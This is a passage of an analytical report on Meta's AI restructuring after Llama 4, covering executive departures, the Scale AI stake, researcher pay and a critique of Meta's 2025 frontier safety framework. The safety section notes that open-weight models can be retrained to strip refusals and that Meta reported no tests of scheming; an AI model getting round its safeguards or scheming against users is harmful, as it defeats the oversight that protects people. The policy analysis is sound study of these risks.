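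Zuckerberg's remarks about the tuned Maverick were relaxed, though he may have been protecting the company in public while he was angry in private. Still, the weak model probably hurt the team more than the misleading score did. Their effects are hard to separate because the leaderboard episode drew so much attention to the model's weakness. If this reading is right, the reorganization gave Meta's staff a much stronger reason to build better models than to report results honestly.

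Al-Dahle lost his authority in stages. At the launch he led GenAI, which built the Llama models, and the teams that put AI features into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On May 27, Cox divided this work between two new units, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Connor Hayes took over the products. Al-Dahle kept the models, in a unit called AGI (artificial general intelligence) Foundations, which he now led with Amir Frenkel. The stated purpose was to release products faster, and the plan did not mention punishment.

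A month later, Zuckerberg put the foundations, product and FAIR teams into MSL under Wang. His memo, which Fortune (2025) obtained, also announced a new lab for the next generation of models. That took away the most important part of Al-Dahle's remaining job.

In August, Wang dissolved AGI Foundations. Al-Dahle and Frenkel were to work on "strategic MSL initiatives" and report to Wang, according to Capital Brief, citing Bloomberg. The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months. The same article cites a New York Times report that Meta would abandon Behemoth after disappointing tests, so the company had probably given up on the model by late summer 2025.

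Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the August restructuring and a hiring freeze "mundane" and said Meta was simply organizing its superintelligence work after bringing in new people, TechYes reports. But by then Al-Dahle had lost the products, the next generation of models and finally his unit in about three months.

His staff moved to MSL's product, infrastructure and research teams. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* notes that Meta did not mention TBD Lab, the group under Wang that builds the most advanced models, among their destinations. This is close to what LeCun meant by "sidelined". Different people therefore seem to have built the Muse models, which limits what we can infer about them from the Llama 4 affair. However, the company's top leaders and the pressure to catch up stayed the same.

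The other managers did not all fare as badly. Built In lists Frenkel as one of the leaders of MSL's infrastructure team, a substantial job. Hayes had already left AI products to run Threads, Meta's text-based social network. The May reorganization had put him in charge of products, not the Llama models, so his move is weak evidence that he was penalized for Llama 4.

Al-Dahle became Airbnb's chief technology officer on January 14, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta's Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026). In its announcement, Airbnb praised him for leading the Llama family, which had more than a billion downloads, and did not mention Llama 4 or the reorganization. His loss of authority at Meta is clearly connected to Llama 4. His departure is likely connected too, but this is less certain because he left five months after Wang dissolved his unit, and for a senior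 job that might have attracted him anyway.

### Departures with other causes

Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, announced on Tuesday, April 1, 2025, that she would leave at the end of May after eight years at the company, as the Associated Press (2025) reported the next day. Llama 4 came out that Saturday, so its reception can't have caused her decision. She is nonetheless the person most often wrongly included among those who lost authority because of Llama 4.

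The timing alone doesn't rule out that Pineau resigned in protest at something Meta did before the launch, as the anonymous post alleged, because Meta was already testing its many LMArena variants in March. But Pineau worked in FAIR, not GenAI, and she promoted the Llama 4 models on the weekend of their release. VentureBeat reports that she also wrote that she had "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers. People leaving a company often write such things, but someone who resigned over rigged tests would have had little reason to promote the model. Heise's *Head of AI research leaves Meta* says her public post did not make her reason for leaving entirely clear, and describes her as wanting to make room for others.

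Most of the original Llama researchers also left too early for Llama 4 to be the reason. Dow Jones reported that 11 of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left by May 2025, and Smith reports that more than half left within months of the paper's publication in 2023. LeCun said that "a lot of people have left" but gave no names or numbers, so his remark doesn't show how much Llama 4 added to turnover that was already high.

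LeCun lost standing because of the reorganization. Wang, then 28, replaced Cox as LeCun's superior in mid-2025, and the August restructuring kept that arrangement. The change seems to have affected LeCun's work very little. According to Ngo, LeCun said that Wang did not actively direct him and that nobody tells "a researcher like me" what to do. He described Wang as a fast learner with no research experience.

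By November 2025 LeCun had told colleagues that he planned to leave. He disagreed with Meta about language models in general, not about how it had tested Llama 4, and he called the new recruits "completely LLM-pilled". He said staying had become "politically difficult". FAIR had also been in decline for some time. Former employees told Fortune that it was "dying a slow death" as Meta prioritized commercial AI teams, and Meta cut jobs in October, shortly before news of LeCun's plans. If Llama 4 had been better, LeCun might not have been given a new superior, but Meta would also have become more committed to the technology he rejected.

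## What did the Scale AI stake, the new lab and the pay offers buy?

In the memo after their 44-minute call, Wang advised Zuckerberg to rely on "talent density", a few very good people rather than many, and to be willing to start from scratch. Witman reports that Zuckerberg also needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs, and Wang got the job. Over the next year and a half, Meta spent enormous sums on a small group of people and moved or dismissed many existing employees.

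The money got Meta an experienced research team within months and competitive models about a year later. It didn't give Meta formal control of Scale AI, and the first new model owed more to Llama 4 than Meta's announcements suggested.

Their podcast interview with Stripe cofounder John Collison, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), came out on the day Meta released the model of that name. The two executives had a product to promote and were describing events from eighteen months earlier, so their account is probably tidier than what happened. It is still the most direct evidence that Llama 4's weakness set off the overhaul, because Zuckerberg made the decision and gave that weakness as his reason.

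Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said much the same in July 2026, in the interview *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said that Zuckerberg saw AI as one of Meta's many bets until Llama 4 disappointed, and that he then saw it as the foundation of the whole company and took personal charge of getting computing power and researchers.

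Bosworth also explained why Llama 4 was weak. A lab normally has some people improving its current model while others explore new approaches for later ones. He said Meta put all of that work into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline", so it had no new approaches ready for Llama 4 and fell behind on reasoning and on the mixture-of-experts design. If this is right, in mid-2025 Meta lacked people who had already spent a year or two on the newer methods. The fastest way to get them was to hire from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

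### The Scale AI deal

Scale AI hires people to write, label and rate the examples that AI models learn from. On June 12, 2025, it announced that Meta would invest $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, in a deal that valued it at more than $29 billion. Wang, Scale's chief executive, would move to Meta but keep a seat on Scale's board, and Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, would become interim chief executive. Fortune (2025) called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", meaning a purchase made mainly to get a company's staff.

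Wang later told the podcaster David Senra that the Scale AI deal took five or six weeks from the first call, according to a Chinese translation of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Press reports from that June put the price at up to $15 billion. In its accounts for the quarter, Meta (2025) recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an equity investment and the rest elsewhere. Meta's net income that quarter was $18.3 billion, more than the reported price of the stake.

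Meta may have put little of this money into Scale's business. Two days before the announcement, *Meta takes 49% stake in Scale AI for $14.8 billion* (2025) cited a report in The Information that Meta would send cash directly to Scale's shareholders, including the investment firms Accel, Index Ventures and Founders Fund. Companies usually take investment to pay for growth, but in this deal, as The Information described it, investors sold part of their holdings to Meta and Scale's founder went to work there.

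Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, as a Scale spokesperson confirmed at the time, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. Meta told its own shareholders that it has no "significant influence" over Scale's operations. Under American accounting rules, an investor with at least 20% of a company's voting shares is normally presumed to have such influence and has to report its share of the company's profits and losses. An investor without votes can usually avoid this. Meta's claim is harder to accept in the ordinary sense of the words, because Meta held nearly half of Scale's value and employed one of its directors, and Scale had announced that the deal would "substantially expand" its business with Meta, as Fortune (2025) reported.

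Meta's most likely reason for buying a minority stake was regulation. CNBC reported that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risks of a full acquisition, according to The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025). Meta had particular cause to worry because the US Federal Trade Commission was trying to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial had ended on May 27, about two weeks before the Scale announcement, and Meta was still waiting for the verdict. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* also connects the structure to that case. A non-voting stake also reduced the risk of delay, because American rules that require companies to notify regulators before a large purchase generally cover voting shares. Meta was in a hurry, so avoiding a delay may have mattered as much as the outcome of any review.

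Scale also had a reason to stay independent, because it worked for Meta's competitors. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) immediately pointed out that Google and OpenAI were customers and that the deal put Scale's future in doubt. Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort*, an aggregator's summary, lists Google and Microsoft among major clients that were moving away because they did not want to share proprietary data with a company so close to a rival. The stake's lack of votes did not reassure them, because they were worried about who might see their orders for training data, which reveal what a lab is trying to teach its next model.

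A small group of Scale employees went to Meta with Wang. In July 2025, Scale laid off about 200 of those who stayed, or 14% of its staff.

Meta's investment therefore damaged Scale's business. If losing customers cut Scale's value by a third, Meta's stake would have lost nearly $4.8 billion, more than three times the largest pay package reported that summer. Meta presumably knew this could happen, so it must have valued Wang, secure access to Scale's data, or both very highly.

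Wang was an unusual choice because he is not a computer scientist (Goldman 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*) and Meta already employed many people with far more research experience. But Scale had worked closely with the leading labs, and Zuckerberg believed Wang's contacts and intensity could help rebuild Meta's research, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*, which drew on interviews with current and former employees in June 2026. On this view, Meta hired Wang mainly to recruit others.

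### A small lab inside a large one

In early June 2025, Zuckerberg was reportedly recruiting a team of about 50 in person at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto (Fortune, 2025). MSL, which he announced on June 30, was much bigger because it also took in Meta's existing AI teams. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, joined to run AI products and applied research alongside Wang. In his memo, Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

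The new division therefore contained both the small elite team that Wang had recommended and the large organization that Wang had advised Zuckerberg he didn't need. By August Wang oversaw thousands of people. That month, Wang split them into four groups, which Built In describes:

- **TBD Lab** (for "to be determined") trains Meta's largest models. Wang runs it directly.
- **FAIR** does long-term research. Rob Fergus led it, with LeCun as chief scientist.
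- **Products and Applied Research**, under Friedman, puts the models into Meta's apps.
- **MSL Infra**, under Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel, runs the computing systems.

Wang justified the split in a memo, writing that Meta had to organize around "research, product and infra" if it took superintelligence seriously (quoted in ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*).

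In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL but spared TBD Lab, Axios reported. In a memo to staff, which invest24 reproduces, Meta said the cuts did not mean lower investment, it would keep hiring, and "our goal is to enable MSL to move faster". It promised to help most of those affected find other jobs at the company.

The arithmetic supports Meta's explanation. A research scientist at Meta had a median pay of about $400,000 a year, according to Fortune (2025). At that rate, 600 jobs cost around $240 million a year, about as much as three of the largest packages that Meta was reportedly offering. A company trying to save money would have started elsewhere. (Meta has also had several rounds of layoffs across the whole company, and those did aim to offset its spending on AI, according to the Financial Times.)

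MSL has changed again since then. In March 2026, Meta put applied AI engineering into a separate organization outside Wang's control. By June, TBD Lab had about 100 researchers working in a part of Meta's headquarters that requires special badges. Wang and Zuckerberg both have offices there, and security has occasionally caught other employees trying to sneak in. In the Senra interview that October, Wang said that more than 200 researchers reported directly to him.

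Wang justifies such a flat structure by arguing that research is more like digging for diamonds than building a skyscraper. A few discoveries account for most of the value and nobody can schedule them, so layers of management add little. That may be true of a hundred hand-picked researchers, but Meta seems to have found that it isn't true everywhere. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that after a year of telling managers to write code, Meta was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to lead teams again.

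### What Meta offered researchers

The most famous figure for Meta's pay offers came from a competitor. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast *Uncapped* that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with signing bonuses of $100 million and annual pay above that. He said he was pleased that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Many news outlets then repeated the $100 million bonus as fact, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler found "sort of wild".

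Bosworth responded at a company meeting, a recording of which was leaked to The Verge, that "Sam is just being dishonest here," because Altman had implied that Meta was doing this for everyone, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) reports that a researcher Meta had recruited also denied that anyone was getting such a bonus.

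Bosworth did not deny the amount, though. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that he told employees Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation and was filling a small number of leadership roles that "do command a premium". So he and Altman disagreed about how many people got these offers and what form the money took. The form matters because an employee could leave soon after getting a $100 million signing bonus and keep most of it, unless the contract says otherwise, but would have to stay four years to earn the same amount in stock. The stock's value would also depend on Meta's share price.

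Wired then reported larger sums. Siegler's *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer* quotes its finding that Meta was offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and had made at least ten offers on this scale to OpenAI staff. Ten is a lot for what Bosworth called a small number of leadership roles, but Meta was far from offering such sums to everyone.

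The highest figure came from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in August 2025 that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. The package would have reached that total only if Tulloch had earned top bonuses and Meta's stock had done extraordinarily well.

| Reported figure | Who reported it | Period and conditions | Outcome | Denial |
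|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million bonus, plus more than that each year | Altman | Bonus on signing | Altman said OpenAI's best people refused | Bosworth called Altman dishonest; a recruit denied the bonuses |
| $100 million | Bosworth, in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* | Total compensation, for a few senior roles | Offered to some new hires | None; this was Meta's own account |
| Up to $300 million | Wired, quoted by Siegler | Four years, over $100 million in the first | At least ten offers to OpenAI staff; number accepted unknown | Bosworth had already disputed that such offers were widespread |
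| $200 million | Bloomberg, in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* | Several years | Accepted by Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on foundation models | None known |
| Up to $1.5 billion | The Wall Street Journal | At least six years; depended on bonuses and stock price | Tulloch refused, but joined Meta in October 2025 on unpublished terms | A Meta spokesperson called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

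Pang's package is the only one in the table that a named person is known to have accepted. It was more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. The other figures are maximums, rejected offers, or both. Reporters also hear about the most extreme offers first, so the typical recruit almost certainly got much less. Bort and Temkin described "multi-million" packages, and the Financial Times described "multimillion-dollar salaries". Both terms could mean anything from a few million dollars up.

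Even so, a package of $300 million over four years comes to $75 million a year, more than four times the median pay of an S&P 500 chief executive in 2024, which was $17.1 million according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It is also nearly 190 times the median pay of a Meta research scientist.

Altman claimed that OpenAI was keeping its best people, but by the end of June several of its researchers had left for Meta. Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, judged the claim at least partly wrong. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it felt as if someone was "breaking into our home", and the company began to adjust its pay. Bosworth had complained that Altman was countering Meta's offers, which also suggests that OpenAI was taking them seriously.

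### Why a $300 million researcher could look cheap

Meta's capital spending, most of which goes into data centers and their chips, was $72.2 billion in 2025. The company expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. At the 2025 rate, $300 million covers about a day and a half of that spending, and at the 2026 rate it covers less than a day.

If a researcher who costs $75 million a year makes Meta's computing just 0.1% more productive, the gain on $72.2 billion of spending roughly covers the salary. On the 2026 budget, 0.06% would be enough. Meta claims a more than tenfold saving since Maverick, which suggests that better training methods can save far more than this. However, no single researcher achieved that saving, and some of it came from methods that the whole industry was adopting.

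This calculation is too generous to Meta. Much of the spending has nothing to do with frontier models. Meta's first forecast for 2026 attributed the increase in spending to both MSL and its core business, which is mostly advertising. If only a quarter of the 2025 spending supported MSL, the researcher would need to improve productivity by about 0.4%. That is still a low bar for someone who understands how to train a reasoning model, but a high one for someone who only worked at the same lab as people who do. Meta also needs to compare each recruit with the person it could have hired for $5 million, and nobody outside the company can tell how much better the recruit is.

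Generous offers also lead other researchers to ask for more, including those a company already employs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes how rivals responded by hiring key people from Meta and from each other, which drove up pay across the industry. Some of Meta's money replaced stock that recruits gave up by leaving their previous employers, so they gained less than the headline figures imply.

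Computing power was part of the offer. Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that Meta's planned data centers would help it attract researchers, and implied that each researcher would have more chips than at other labs. Palazzolo notes in *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals* that companies such as OpenAI are sometimes short of chips for developing new models. Meta's spending on data centers and its spending on pay therefore reinforced each other, since researchers wanted the chips and Meta needed people who could use them well.

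A second-best model can also be worth having. According to Bosworth, Meta pays to use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A competitive model of its own limits what those companies can charge and means Meta doesn't depend on rivals for something its products need. Meta therefore gets some return even if it never leads, which makes the investment easier to justify than if first place were the only aim.

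### Who left

Some recruits did not stay long. Pang left for OpenAI after seven months, according to the Financial Times. If Meta had spread the $200 million evenly over four years, Pang would have earned about $29 million in that time. The actual amount depends on terms that neither side has published, and OpenAI may have compensated Pang for the pay lost by leaving, as Meta had done for others. Wired reported in August 2025 that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month.

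These departures don't show that the hiring failed. A new recruit can share most of what they know about rival methods within months, so Meta may have gotten much of what it wanted from Pang. But a researcher who returns to OpenAI can also bring back a good idea of Meta's plans. When researchers move this often, a lab can more easily pay to learn roughly what its rivals know than to gain a lasting lead.

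Meta was still hiring in the same way a year later. Luke Metz joined MSL in August 2026. He had returned to OpenAI only earlier that year, after a period at Thinking Machines Lab (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). In November Meta bought Conductor, a startup whose app runs several AI coding agents at once, for MSL (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure and one of the people behind its data centers, will leave in early 2027. He has worked at Meta since 2009 (财经网, 2026, *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职*).

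### What the new lab produced

Meta presented Muse Spark as part of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). But several people who built the model told the Financial Times that TBD Lab had trouble creating an entirely new codebase for training models. The lab eventually built Muse Spark partly with code and datasets from Llama 4. It also used other developers' open models in training, including Chinese ones. When Wang suggested that the lab had developed the model "from scratch", some employees resented the lack of credit for the Llama team.

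Meta only partly followed Wang's advice to start from scratch. It replaced the leadership and put new researchers in charge, but it kept some of the old team's work, which makes sense for a company in a hurry. So Llama 4 was less of a loss than its reception suggested, and the recruits can't take all the credit for Muse Spark.

Muse Spark scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a demanding test of answers to medical questions, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Fortune reports. But Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and at long tasks that a model carries out on its own, the areas in which Anthropic was growing fastest. Meta employees who tried Muse Spark for software development still preferred Anthropic's Claude. In July 2026 Zuckerberg conceded that Meta's work on agentic AI was going more slowly than he had hoped (Wheatley, 2026,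 *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast as*).

Former Meta employees disagreed about how much credit Wang deserved. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice president of AI research there, said the amount TBD Lab did in a short time was "very impressive". Another former employee said that Wang and Zuckerberg had "set a pretty low bar" for Muse Spark while other labs were moving fast. They can both be right, because building a competitive model in nine months with a new team is difficult, but Meta was still about half a year behind the leaders that summer.

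The Muse app, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its users, is probably the best example in favor of talent density. Fewer than 200 people worked on the app and its model, according to Wang. They had a prototype within two weeks in February 2026, but it worked only some of the time, and they spent seven months making it reliable. They listed more than a hundred things a good assistant should be able to do and set a minimum standard for each. Many versions of the model met 80 of the standards and missed 20. The first version to meet them all was a specially trained form of Muse Spark 1.3.

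Meta launched the app in the United States on September 8, and people downloaded it 2.5 million times in about two weeks. That doesn't show how many kept using it, and Meta could promote it to its billions of users, which few startups could do. Meta worked on the app for seven months and held back an important product because it wasn't good enough, even though the company was well behind its rivals and under pressure from investors. The delay counts against the idea that a company in Meta's position will release whatever it has as soon as it can. But it is little evidence of how Meta handles dangerous capabilities, because the standards Wang described were about quality rather than catastrophic risk.

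Muse Wonder followed in October. It was the first of the lab's models that Meta itself called frontier-class, sixteen months after the Scale deal.

By then Meta had committed far more money to data centers than to people. Its shares had already fallen in October 2025, when it raised the low end of its 2025 spending forecast from $66 billion to $70 billion and warned of a notably larger increase in 2026, according to Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025). Its first forecast for 2026 was $115 billion to $135 billion, which it later raised. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors cared about superintelligence mainly as a way to improve Meta's products and sell more advertising, so they were unlikely to be patient with a model that did neither.

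Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 he was about to "write this check" for $100 billion or $200 billion, even though "we haven't seen the models yet". He asked Wang whether it was going to work. He gave the figure offhand, but it is close to what Meta now spends in a year.

Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, was blunter. Around the same time, at a gathering of executives in Hawaii, she repeatedly took Wang aside to tell him, as he remembers it, that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" and that "this model has to work". Li was talking about the model's quality, but Wang was also responsible for its safety. During that first year he reshaped Meta's AI safety work, with a new team known internally as TBA, for "To Be Aligned".

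## What did the 2025 framework require, and did it cover Llama 4?

The safety work that Wang took over in mid-2025 was based on a policy Meta had published that February, two months before Llama 4. Meta had promised to write such a policy in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The AI companies that signed agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable and to tell the public how they would avoid them. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published policies.

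Read literally, Meta's policy did not apply to Llama 4 because the model was too far behind the best models. Meta tested it for catastrophic risks anyway, but the model card described the tests in too little detail for an outsider to judge the result.

Meta did not intend the policy to end its open releases. Its announcement of the framework, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), argued first for open models, saying that open-sourcing AI was "not optional" if America was to lead in technology. It added that open release makes models safer because outsiders can test them and report what they find.

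### From catastrophic outcomes to release decisions

Some developers define danger by what a model can do. Meta (2025) started from the harms it wanted to prevent and worked backward to the ways a model could help cause them. It listed six catastrophic outcomes in two domains. The three in cybersecurity were an automated break-in at a well-protected company, the automated discovery and use of serious software flaws before anyone can fix them, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The other three concerned chemical and biological weapons:

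- people with low or moderate skill getting known weapons of medium impact
- highly skilled people getting high-impact biological weapons
- highly skilled people developing biological weapons with new capabilities

For each outcome, Meta described one or more threat scenarios and gave examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need. In one scenario, a small group with little training reliably carries out complex laboratory procedures. To enable this, the model would have to reproduce complete protocols and interpret scientific data such as images. Meta kept the detailed steps secret for security reasons.

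A risk had to pass four tests to be included:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a path from the model to the harm and simulate part of it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm is large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** existing tools can't already produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in those hands.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it begins.

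The last test rules out most harms that build up slowly. Meta also left out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, which it added only in 2026. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* called it strange to consider only misuse when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend of 2025. Meta did not explain which test the excluded risks had failed, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI.

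The framework required Meta to begin testing a model during training. Meta would compare the new model with a "reference class" of similar models and check an early version for the enabling capabilities. Training would continue unless the model performed well enough on all of them, in which case Meta would test whether it could carry out the scenario itself. Meta would then assign the model to one of three thresholds. The middle one depended on *uplift*, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to complete a task.

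| Threshold | Test | Response | Access until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate this in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift toward a scenario but doesn't enable one | Do not release | A core research team |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the type of release |

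The "Do not release" rule for high-risk models applies only until Meta has added enough mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate. This approach makes sense for a model that runs on Meta's own servers, but with open weights it works only if the safeguards withstand attempts to remove them.

A critical rating could also be lowered. Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the model and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and test again, and the rating could drop to high. This has some logic, since a person who can design a pathogen but can't produce it hasn't caused a catastrophe. But a model whose test results first required Meta to stop could still be released once Meta had revised its scenarios and added safeguards.

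None of the thresholds contains a number. Meta wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet measure uplift definitively, so senior decision-makers would approve each judgment after hearing from experts. Below the critical threshold, they would also weigh the model's benefits. Meta's description of the science was fair in early 2025, but this process let executives of a company that wanted to release the model decide what "significant" meant.

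### Rules that loosened as rivals advanced

Meta defined the framework's scope in two incompatible ways. The introduction applies it to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the glossary defines frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities. A model that only matched the best would meet the first definition but not the second, and a slightly weaker model would meet neither.

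The exemption matters less if Meta chose to apply the framework more broadly, as it was free to do. But the framework's tests also depended on what rivals had built. Under the glossary's definition, a model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta also defined uplift studies as comparisons with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

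Suppose, using invented numbers, that untrained people can complete 20% of a dangerous laboratory procedure with books and the internet, 60% with a rival's model, and 55% with a new, slightly weaker model from Meta. Meta's model adds a significant 35 percentage points over books and the internet, but nothing for people who also have the rival's model. It isn't critical, because the scenario could happen without it, and it isn't high, because it gives no significant uplift over the rival's model. It is therefore moderate, and Meta may release the weights.

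This is the right answer if the rival's model is already free to download. But if the rival runs its model on its own servers, refuses dangerous requests and watches for misuse, attackers might get from 20% to only 25% with it. Meta's model, downloaded and stripped of its safeguards, would take them to 55%. That is 30 points more than the rival's, and would make Meta's model the most dangerous one attackers could use.

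Meta never specified whether the "existing AI models" in the comparison should have their safeguards on or off. The framework's glossary arguably implies an answer, because its test is whether the scenario would occur, and a rival's model that attackers can't use doesn't make it occur. The Center for AI Policy raised a similar question about whether a model still "uniquely" enables a harm if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. The unnamed leaders who approved releases had to settle such questions themselves.

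In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them, some for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). That is close to the second cybersecurity outcome on Meta's list. Anthropic restricted access to the model. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could have argued that a slightly weaker Meta model enabled nothing new, even though criminals could download it but could not get Mythos.

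Two less obvious clauses had the same effect. The first committed Meta to a special threat-modeling exercise before development only if it expected a model to "significantly exceed" current frontier capabilities, and a company that is behind its rivals seldom expects that. The second let Meta remove outcomes that stopped meeting its tests, and an outcome might no longer count as net new once a rival's model made it possible.

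Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, like Meta, had provisions that measured them against competitors, and warned that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. The usual defense of such provisions is that fixed standards would put a careful company at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the total risk. This defense is strongest when a rival's model is as easy to misuse as the company's own. Anthropic's clause was an exception that it might use if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, whereas Meta built the comparison into the definition of its highest threshold. In 2026 Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", a test that more models can meet.

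### What Meta published about Llama 4

Llama 4 Maverick was far enough behind the best models to fall outside both definitions of scope. Behemoth is harder to classify, since it beat some leading models and trailed others in Meta's own tests. The framework applied to development as well as release, so if Behemoth was as good as Meta hoped, it was arguably covered while Meta was still training it.

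Meta described its risk tests in the Llama 4 model card, the document that accompanies the download. According to an excerpt on ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, the card lists three critical risk areas: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety, and help with cyberattacks. Meta wrote that it worked with subject experts and regularly had testers try to provoke harmful answers. The three areas only partly match the framework's two domains. The framework doesn't mention child safety or nuclear weapons, which suggests Meta organized the card around its general risk process.

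The best comparison with other developers is the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which rates Meta's account of its weapons and cyberattack tests as having "minimal details" and no quantitative results for either. Meta said that experts had designed weapons tests but did not describe them. It also said it had tested whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks and find and exploit security flaws, but did not report how well the model did. The comparison lists no tests of whether Llama 4 could do AI research or scheme against its users.

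| Developer and model | Pages on frontier risks | Quantitative results | Framework classification listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, o3 | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0 | No | No |

Page counts are a crude measure, and two of the longer documents cover more than one model. The missing results are a bigger problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stated how their models rated under their own safety policies, so readers could compare the ratings with the evidence. The comparison lists no such rating for Llama 4. Meta did publish more than DeepSeek, its closest competitor in open-weight models, whose report on R1 contained nothing on safety testing.

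It is also unclear who approved the release. Under the framework, that decision belonged to "a leadership team", which could also ask for more tests or require more mitigations. Meta did not say who was on this team or whether any member was independent of the people building the model. Al-Dahle announced the launch and ran the group that developed Llama 4, but that doesn't show that he signed off on the model's catastrophic risks.

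Llama 4 probably deserved a moderate rating. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were already free to download and scored higher than Maverick on Epoch AI's index, so Meta's release gave most attackers little they didn't already have. The comparison is imperfect because Llama 4 could read images and the two DeepSeek models could not, and interpreting images is one of the abilities Meta listed for laboratory work. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model released the following month, might be able to help people develop weapons, and added stricter safeguards. Maverick probably had not reached that level, given its poor results elsewhere. But this argument is based on general benchmarks and other companies' models, because Meta did not report the results of its own tests.

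### What open weights ruled out

Meta could not update or withdraw copies of Llama 4 that people had already downloaded. Its framework listed fine-tuning, misuse filters, sanctions screening, blocking by location, and staged release as examples of mitigations for several kinds of release. Few of these still work after a download. Users can retrain a model to undo its refusals, or run it without filters. Screening and blocking can limit who downloads the weights from Meta, but not who gets a copy from someone else. Staged release gives other people time to prepare, but the weights still become public.

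Meta did plan to account for later improvements by testing each model with the tools an attacker might use to make it more capable. But it referred to tools in the "current ecosystem", and people can keep attaching better tools to an open model for years. Meta said it might reevaluate models after revising the framework, though a worse rating would have had no practical effect on existing copies of a released Llama model. Meta listed better ways to monitor open models after release as a subject for future research.

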